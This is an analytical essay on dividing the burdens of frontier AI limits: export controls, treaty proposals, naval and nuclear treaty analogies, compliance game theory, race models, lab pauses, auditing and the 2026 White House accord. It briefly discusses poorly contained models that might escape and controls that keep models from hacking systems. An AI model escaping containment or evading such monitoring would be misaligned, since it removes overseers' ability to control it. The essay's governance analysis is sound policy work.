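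American chip policy shows what can happen when they have none. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let 18 allies and partners import advanced chips freely and set per-country caps for many others, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). India, Brazil and Poland were not among the 18. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. But the replacement requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-linked buyers. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approval and face immediate disruption unless they already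 have the other.

These countries bear a burden because of where they are and who their customers are. A Malaysian data centre may lose its main tenant even though Malaysia has trained no dangerous AI. Under the contribution principle, Malaysia should be the last to bear the burden.

Middle powers such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates mainly want chips and a place in the industry. Poorer countries may care more about getting useful models cheaply. Many of the free models they can download come from the Chinese labs that the controls restrict most, so limiting those labs also leaves poor users with fewer free models. But the same users would be safer if fewer developers published the weights of dangerous models. Exempting models that test below a set level of danger would preserve access to most of the models they use now.

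The Toda Peace Institute thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern a danger of this size. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wide legitimacy would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

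Exposure to harm is a sensible basis for giving a country a seat in the negotiations, because the people who would be harmed have the strongest reason to insist on good tests. It is less useful for deciding how much compute each country gets. Frontier AI could also advance faster than nearly 200 governments can reach an agreement. The United States and China could agree on an emergency limit between themselves and submit its renewal to the wider group, which would at least keep them from making a temporary deal permanent on their own.

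### Two proposals for an agreement

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP. They would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring.

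The cap is very low, at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach it, while Germany's JUPITER supercomputer would reach it in a little over a day.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run would shrink the leaders' largest runs the most. A lab that now trains with 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its largest run by 99%, or 6.6 halvings, and one that trains with 10^25 would have to cut it by 90%, or 3.3 halvings. A country that has never trained anything above 10^24 would not have to cut its runs today. But the cap applies to each run rather than to a country's total, so the United States could still do many more runs than China, and it would keep the better models it has already built. China would give up its chance to catch up at the frontier, and every other country would give up its chance to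 get there.

Only a uniform cap lets each government tell its public that no other country got better terms, and it makes exceptions easy to spot. But it is unfair because it leaves in place the large differences in models, chips and companies that countries start with. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, so an engineer in Lagos would face the same ban as one in San Francisco without ever having had the same opportunity.

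The AI Futures Project's alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would let AI development continue at a controlled pace. The Project describes its international terms as broadly similar to its domestic proposals. With a 16-to-1 advantage in compute, American labs would keep 16 times as much capability research as China's under any share rule that applied the same percentage to both sides. China would be accepting second place permanently unless it could build more chips, and would probably object to this more than to the MIRI cap.

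Plan A offers China something large in return, though, because all AI research would become public. American labs have more discoveries that others want, so most of the secrets revealed would be theirs. By ChinaTalk's figures, following American work already halves China's gap with the United States, which suggests how much these secrets matter. The Project thinks such openness suits the United States better inside an agreement than outside one. An American negotiator could reasonably ask for the larger share of compute in exchange.

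Both governments would also have to admit inspectors, and the Project expects them to need more access than a domestic regulator would. This may be China's heaviest burden, since its government guards its data centres closely, but it would be a light one for small countries with few chips. If the two powers had to act before they could reliably check compliance, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The United States would then switch off far more chips, but China would have fewer left to run its economy's AI services.

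A long agreement would also build up a large overhang on both sides. To discourage a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, Plan A includes what the Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The side with more chips has more to lose, which offsets some of the advantage that a share rule preserves.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have accepted openly unequal limits before. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted even lower limits.

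Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. As David Evans and Mark Peattie explain in *Kaigun* (1997), the planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific had to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's to win. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just too small by that standard. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times the size, which they thought was large enough to defeat Japan.

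The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% anyway because he thought that Japan could not afford a building race with the United States and would end up with a far worse ratio without a treaty. In return, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, so the American fleet would have no strong base near Japan.

The arrangement held for over a decade before Japan left it. Japan's government accepted limits on smaller warships in London in 1930 over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi later that year. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every country. The others refused, and Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired in 1936.

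Historians disagree about how much the ratio itself contributed. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) emphasizes a group of officers around Katō Kanji who saw the ratio as a national humiliation as well as a military danger, and who gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) puts more weight on politics. The Washington treaty came with agreements on China and the Pacific that eased the rivalry, while the later talks dealt mainly with numbers of ships. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and wanted much more than the earlier settlement allowed.

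Both accounts are compatible with the conclusion that inequality did not stop Japan from joining the treaty and probably would not have ended it by itself. But inequality gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance to raise whenever the terms came up, and they used it more successfully as Japan's ambitions grew.

A 5:3 split of training compute would give China a far larger share than it has now, since the present ratio is about 16 to 1. Beijing might still refuse to sign a document that ranked it second. It might also expect to produce many more chips by the 2030s, when a fixed ratio that was generous at first would hold it back. Negotiators could schedule steps towards parity, or replace the ratio with a single ceiling on capability for both countries. They could also copy the fortification clause by directly addressing the weaker side's security fears, for example with a ban on using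 the strongest models for cyberattacks.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is even more unequal. It recognises the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the others have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

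About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, so unequal terms alone don't make a treaty fail. Many governments were safer if their neighbours had no bomb either. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin also emphasises American pressure, from promises to defend allies to threats of sanctions. Some members therefore obeyed because they were protected or afraid, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they thought the terms were fair.

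India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its leaders have long condemned it for dividing the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. George Perkovich argues in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) that domestic politics and the wish for equal standing shaped India's nuclear programme more than military threats did. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so security surely mattered too. But the treaty's cutoff date made the insult worse, because China had tested early enough to be recognised as a nuclear-weapon state.

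The promise to disarm has caused the longest quarrel. The treaty sets no deadline or numerical target for this. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five powers still have nuclear weapons. In 1995 the other members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, giving up the chance to make renewal depend on progress. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

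An AI agreement that let the leading countries keep their strongest models and forbade all others to build comparable ones would draw the same complaint. Its drafters could make the leaders' obligations easier to check, for instance by requiring the leaders to give other countries a stated amount of computing time each year and to retire or open up those models by a fixed date. They could also have the agreement lapse after five years unless the countries without such models voted to renew it.

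Offering technology in return for restraint is also risky. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) replied that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because these programmes bring closer scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. For AI, the risk depends mostly on what recipients get, which is another reason to offer them supervised services instead of weights or chips.

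A country can also become rich without nuclear weapons, as Japan and Germany did. Nobody knows whether a country can do so without advanced AI. If most future growth depends on models that an agreement reserves for a few states, the other states would give up far more than the non-nuclear states did. A promise of access would then have to include those models.

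## Testing whether developers would comply

A limit on AI can fail because a developer never joins, as India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or because it joins and cheats, as North Korea did before announcing that it was leaving. These failures need different remedies. Paying a developer may persuade it to join, but does little to stop it cheating once it has the money.

### The two conditions

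A developer or government joins an arrangement only if it does at least as well inside as outside. This is the participation constraint:

payoff inside + transfer ≥ payoff outside

The transfer is whatever the party receives for joining, and it is negative for a party that pays. Once inside, the party obeys only if the compliance constraint also holds:

payoff from obeying ≥ payoff from cheating − (chance of detection × penalty)

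The payoffs cover everything the party cares about, which can include safety, reputation and fairness to others as well as profits. A company can't opt out of a national law, though it can move abroad or lobby against it. The first condition therefore matters most for voluntary agreements and treaties.

An agreement to slow down protects its members about equally from catastrophe, but some have to give up much more than others. Those with the most to give up refuse first. Under a 15% share cap, the open-weight lab has more reason to refuse than the leader, because it loses a larger fraction of its research and can't sell the compute that the cap frees.

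The developer most likely to cheat is the one that gains most from cheating, is hardest to catch or has least to lose. Suppose cheating would earn a start-up $100 million and auditors catch one cheat in four. The penalty must then be at least $400 million to deter it. If the start-up is worth only $300 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so no fine will deter them unless auditors catch at least one cheat in three. A leading developer can pay much larger fines, but it also has more compute in which to hide forbidden work.

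### A worked example

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are considering an agreement to slow down. If all three comply, the lower risk is worth 30 to each of them. Slowing down costs A 10, B 20 and C 45. A would have a net gain of 20 and B a net gain of 10, but C would lose 15, so it refuses. The agreement is still worth making, because the total benefit of 90 exceeds the total cost of 75. If A pays C 10 and B pays C 6, the net gains become 10 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so all three do better than with no agreement.

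This solution assumes that there is no agreement if one developer refuses. Suppose instead that any of them could stay out, bear no cost and still gain 20 from the restraint of the other two. Each would then need at least 20 to join, or 60 in total, but the agreement yields a surplus of only 15, so no set of payments can bring in all three. A and B could threaten to call the agreement off unless C joins, but C has little reason to believe them. If the two went ahead without C, A would still net 10 and B would break even, so A would lose by calling the agreement off.

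A penalty for staying out, such as a ban on selling in the members' markets, would help. If the penalty reduced an outsider's payoff by 15, staying out would be worth only 5. A could then pay C 15 and B could pay C 5, which would leave each of the three with 5.

That still doesn't stop members from cheating. A member that secretly carries on saves its own cost but loses 10 of the 30 in benefit, so cheating gains A nothing, B 10 and C 35. The payments don't change these gains if C keeps its money whether or not it cheats. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 20 for B and 70 for C to cancel the gain. Paying C only after an inspection would help somewhat, because losing the 16 would count towards the 70.

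| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all comply | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of complying | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Net, without payments | 20 | 10 | −15 |
| Net, after A pays C 10 and B pays C 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Payoff from staying out, if the others still comply | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from cheating once inside | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Penalty needed if inspectors catch half of all cheats | 0 | 20 | 70 |

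The developer with the heaviest burden therefore needs both the largest payment and the closest inspection. Lightening its burden reduces both needs, which a payment doesn't do. If a more generous allowance cut C's cost from 45 to 25, C would come out 5 ahead without any payment, and its gain from cheating would fall from 35 to 15. This is a practical argument for dividing burdens fairly, provided the extra allowance doesn't undo much of the safety benefit.

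### Agreements that no court can enforce

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined agreements that no outside authority enforces. Such agreements hold only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In both of Barrett's models, they could do little when many countries shared the resource.

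To see why, suppose there are five frontier labs, and each lab that holds back loses 25 but lowers the risk by an amount worth 10 to every lab, including itself. If all five held back, each would net 25. But any one of them could leave and net 40 from the restraint of the other four. Labs would keep leaving until three remained, each netting 5. If one of those three left, the other two would each lose 25 to gain 20 and would leave too, so all three stay. The two labs outside net 30 each.

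This gets worse when labs lose less by holding back. If each lab loses 15 by holding back, two labs are enough to make it worthwhile, so only two do it. If each loses 45, all five are needed and all five join, but each nets only 5. Agreements of this kind therefore achieve the least when the most labs join.

Which labs stay out depends partly on who commits first. A lab that convinces the others it will never join leaves them to bear the burden, and Mark Zuckerberg's public refusal to slow down may have this effect whether or not he intended it. But there are only five labs, and they deal with one another year after year, so they can respond to cheating by speeding up again. Barrett's second model covers such repeated dealings, but it includes only threats that the others would still want to carry out when the time came. A threat to resume a dangerous race may well fail that test, because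 carrying it out would also endanger the labs that made it.

Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its target was given a stricter one for the next period. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Harsher penalties for missing the target would only have given Canada more reason to leave, since it could withdraw with almost no penalty.

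Restricting trade with countries outside an agreement discourages members from leaving, but Barrett warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The equivalent for AI is refusing to sell those countries chips. Chip makers would lose those sales, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. Barrett preferred to break the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments could similarly make one agreement on reporting incidents, another on protecting model weights and a third on automated AI research. A country that rejected the agreement on automated research might still sign the other two.

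### Races with a prize

Developers also want to beat each other, which makes holding back harder for them than for countries that only want others to bear the burden. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety it chose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the enmity to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

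If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader chooses safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, it chooses 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05. Winning that way would be worth about 0.05 to it, the same as it expects if the leader wins (0.25 × (1 − 0.8)), so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could choose 0.75, and the risk would fall to 25%.

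An absolute cap or a capability ceiling lets trailing developers catch up, but in this model a closer race makes the winner less careful. This happens only while each team chooses its own level of safety. If inspectors enforce a minimum, no team can win by going below it. A government that wants to help trailing developers catch up should therefore have its inspections working first.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Publishing capability measures, such as the perplexity scores OpenAI has released, could therefore intensify a race. Publishing evidence of restraint should have the opposite effect, because rivals would see that they can be careful without losing the race.

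In later models, developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) used one to study developers that differ in how many others they compete with and imitate. Speed and safety conflicted less when a few developers had many more connections than the rest, so a regulator might achieve a lot by influencing those few.

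Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how tempting it might be to break a common limit. In Gan's model, three identical labs choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Using the AI Futures Project's example, Gan assumed that racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead agreed on the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

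The labs would not keep to that pace voluntarily. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future (0.25%), *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the labs' total value (one half). With three labs, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. Labs moving together would accept the same month's delay for 0.25 points, because delaying everyone leaves the odds unchanged. At the slow common pace, an extra month is worth only 0.25 points, so each lab would gain by breaking its promise.

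Gan also asked what happens if one lab holds back alone. With the model's basic figures, a lab that slows slightly has no effect on its rivals. If the prize were smaller compared with the labs' existing businesses, the rivals would speed up in response. When one lab slows to the slow common pace, the others slow only part of the way.

A promise to do safety work doesn't solve this either. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan found that even if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs would race faster and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

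These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The labs in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers during the race, and the common pace leaves 0.06% of their compute for capability research, which is nearly a full pause. Gan also set the strength of competition to make racing labs spend half their compute on research, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition is that strong.

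The model treats the labs as identical, so it doesn't show which of them would break an agreement first, but its payoff formula can be applied to a lab that differs from the others. In the basic case, each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning by enough to add 2.5% to its expected value. For a lab with the same odds but no established business, the figure is 5%, because its expected value comes entirely from the prize. A challenger funded on the expectation of winning would therefore be about twice as tempted to speed up as a similar lab with steady profits. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), whose work Gan discusses, found that hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain.

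### Experiments with unequal players

*Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, tested whether inequality makes people worse at avoiding a shared disaster. The researchers put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise there was a 50% chance that everyone lost it.

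A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, every student paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three students paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left them with €28 and €40 respectively when they began making their own choices. Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. When students could announce non-binding pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached it. In the successful unequal groups, the richer students tended to pay more, which reduced the inequality.

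With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. The more useful finding is that unequal groups did about as well as equal ones once they could talk and the richer members showed early that they would pay more. For AI, this suggests that a leading developer should offer to take a larger cut in compute before asking trailing developers to cut theirs.

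*Social Dilemmas Among Unequals* (Oliver Hauser and colleagues, 2019) studied people who differ both in how much they have and in how much good their contributions do. The combination of these differences affects whether both people gain from cooperating. For example, one partner has 75 and the other has 25, and an experimenter multiplies whatever each contributes and divides the total equally. If the multiplier is 1.9 for the richer partner and 1.3 for the poorer one, and both contribute everything, each gets 87.5, so both gain. If the multipliers are swapped, each gets 72.5, and the richer partner would do better to keep the 75.

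In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, cooperation quickly broke down when the richer participants were the less productive ones. Total earnings were highest when the more productive participants had more to give. In AI, a developer's productivity would correspond to how much danger it removes by giving up a unit of research. If the leader's research is the most dangerous, a rule under which the leader gives up the most should be fairly stable. If the main danger comes from small labs that publish their weights, the same rule would make the leader give up a great deal for little extra safety, and the leader might well drop out.

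*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that simulated an AI race directly. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was further ahead won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen unsafe development might lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

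Raising this maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Players responded more to each other. When the players were level and one had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had both just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when Fernández Domingos and Han left out players' first-round choices. It also doesn't seem to hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their main predictions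 had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of inequality by assigning it at random, which nobody can do to AI companies. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at a company. A student spends an hour risking €40 that the experimenters provided, while a chief executive answers to shareholders and may expect to deal with the same rivals for a decade. Companies can also sign contracts and hire inspectors. These differences could make companies either more or less cooperative than students.

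The experiment is also unrealistic because every player knows that the target is €120 and that the risk of disaster if they miss it is 50%. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups usually avoided disaster when they knew the exact threshold, but failed when they knew only its range. AI developers don't even know the range with any confidence, so the success rates in Tavoni's experiment probably overstate how often they would succeed.

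### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their restraint depend on what others do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous abilities, but lets it lower them if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

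Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The 80,000 Hours paraphrase, that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does, is too harsh, because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the conditions right after the sentence that the critics quoted, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because every poorly contained model is another one that might escape, however careless other developers are. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could gradually lower everyone else's standards, although the others would stay slightly above its own. OpenAI could reduce this problem by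 limiting the clause to misuse and letting an outsider check whether its conditions are met.

Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog generally hostile to the company, said Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because some rival would always refuse. This is a fair objection, but requiring unanimity also prevents a lab from gaining from the others' restraint while refusing to slow down itself. In the example with five labs and a cost of 25, a lab that refuses to join a unanimous pledge gets nothing instead of 25.

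The drawback is that a single lab that doesn't believe in the danger can block the pledge. If the pledge took effect once four labs had joined, one refusal wouldn't block it. The four would net 15 each, and the fifth would get 40 without joining. The four could then ask a government to impose the limit on the fifth, which would be easier than asking it to limit all five.

### Pauses at a company's own expense

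OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 without waiting for other developers. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

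The costs are only partly visible. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A rival without monitoring can spend that compute on something else. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. This is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its research probably cost far more. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

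A company can have selfish reasons to pause even if its rivals don't. OpenAI had just had an accident and had found early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, so the next accident was most likely to happen there. A pause for security work can pay for itself if it prevents a theft or a lawsuit. Self-interest can justify a pause of a few weeks, but probably not one that lasts until the whole industry is safe, because most of the benefit would go to others.

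Restraint can also help a company recruit. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi quotes this with some approval but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example makes others race towards superintelligence. Recruiting rewards practices that candidates can see and admire, and these may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

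These incentives may not last. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If a rival's AI could do all of the rival's research, a lab that paused for a month might fall several months behind by today's pace. Stopping alone would therefore set a lab back further just as the danger grew. 80,000 Hours also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A company that sets its own pause can also end it before anyone else is satisfied.

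It is unclear how anyone outside Anthropic could confirm that its six-week delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The same problem applies to Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build more capable ones. Anthropic alone decides which work counts as exempt safety research, and it hasn't said that anyone will check. It also kept releasing products during the delay, including two new models on 9 November.

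Some outside evidence supports the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was postponing the training run by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the schedule probably changed. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would want better proof, because the threat of a lawsuit protects investors from being misled about costs, and few would sue over a training run that began a week early.

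The compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose could provide it, because they would record who ran each job, when, on which model and whether the results went into training. An auditor who checked the logs against the chips the company owns could confirm that no large training run took place between November and January. The logs would also show whether anybody had used a new model for forbidden work during the 14 days. Larsen and Dean argue that such disclosures would let rivals trust a company that says it is slowing down, and might encourage those rivals to slow down too.

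Evaluators already work inside some companies. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure the pace of its research, although Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. Checking a start date would reveal much less about how a company trains its models, so companies should find it easier to accept.

Regular checks can deter long-running violations even if each one is fairly weak. If an auditor checks every two weeks and each check independently has a 10% chance of exposing a violation, a company that cheats for a year has about a 94% chance of being caught. A company that cheats for only two weeks has a 10% chance, so deterring it would take a penalty at least ten times its gain. Penalties also have to come quickly, because a fine that a court imposes three years later would do little to deter a company that expects to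 win the race within a year. Auditors therefore need the support of someone who can stop the work within days.

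## Making and applying the rules so that developers accept them

An official who can stop a company's training run within days has great power over that company, and its managers will want to know what gives the official the right to use it. This is a question about legitimacy, which has two meanings. In the first, a regime is legitimate if it has a right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) proposes three conditions for international bodies: they must not commit serious injustices, must do more good than any feasible alternative, and must largely keep to their own goals and procedures. In the second meaning, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it has the right to rule, whether or not they are correct.

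Developers can be wrong about whether a body has the right to regulate them. A licensing board run by the leading labs might win everyone's trust while quietly keeping rivals out. An honest and competent regulator might face a trailing lab that is convinced the scheme is a plot against it. The regulator can still enforce a limit, but it will need more inspectors and larger penalties to do it.

### Why belief affects obedience

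The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who thought the authorities were legitimate said they broke the law less often than others who thought they were just as likely to be caught. People who had dealt with the police or the courts judged them mainly by whether officials had listened, stayed neutral and shown respect, and less by whether they had won or lost.

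Later experiments gave mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police follow a script designed to be fair and polite at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers who returned a survey thought better of the police. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers' trust fell slightly. Neither trial measured whether drivers obeyed more. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that people who feel fairly treated obey more, but that nobody had shown that fair treatment is the cause; law-abiding people may simply think better of the police.

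Kristina Murphy, Tom Tyler and Amy Curtis (2009) analyzed surveys on taxes, social security and policing, and found that fair treatment was most closely linked to compliance among people who doubted the law itself. If companies respond similarly, fair procedure will improve compliance most at trailing labs that think the limit is a mistake.

Companies may react differently from resentful motorists, because a chief executive answers to shareholders who care about profit. Still, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that Australian nursing homes improved more after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had trusted them. Nursing homes are small and their managers deal with inspectors in person, so the result probably applies better to a start-up than to Google.

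Margaret Levi's account of obedience depends less on feelings. No government can audit every taxpayer, so it relies on what *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which most people choose to pay and the state punishes those it catches not paying. People keep paying as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that others are paying their share. *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) applies the same idea to conscription. In 1942 Canada's government asked voters to release it from a promise, made largely to French Canadians, not to conscript men for service overseas. Most of the country agreed, but nearly three quarters of Quebec's voters refused. French Canadians had never been as keen on the war, so the broken promise can't explain all of the difference.

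*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005) tested something close to Levi's idea on companies. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about penalties imposed on other polluters. Nearly nine in ten could recall one, and 63% said they had taken some action in response. But most were already complying, and the researchers concluded that hearing about penalties mainly reassured them that they were not foolish to comply. A regulator that punishes an AI developer for cheating should therefore publicize the penalty, mainly to reassure the developers that obeyed the rules.

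### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

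1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

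In early December officials met the companies to set dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. The companies may therefore hire auditors before there are any standards to audit against. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the six audits may be hard to compare.

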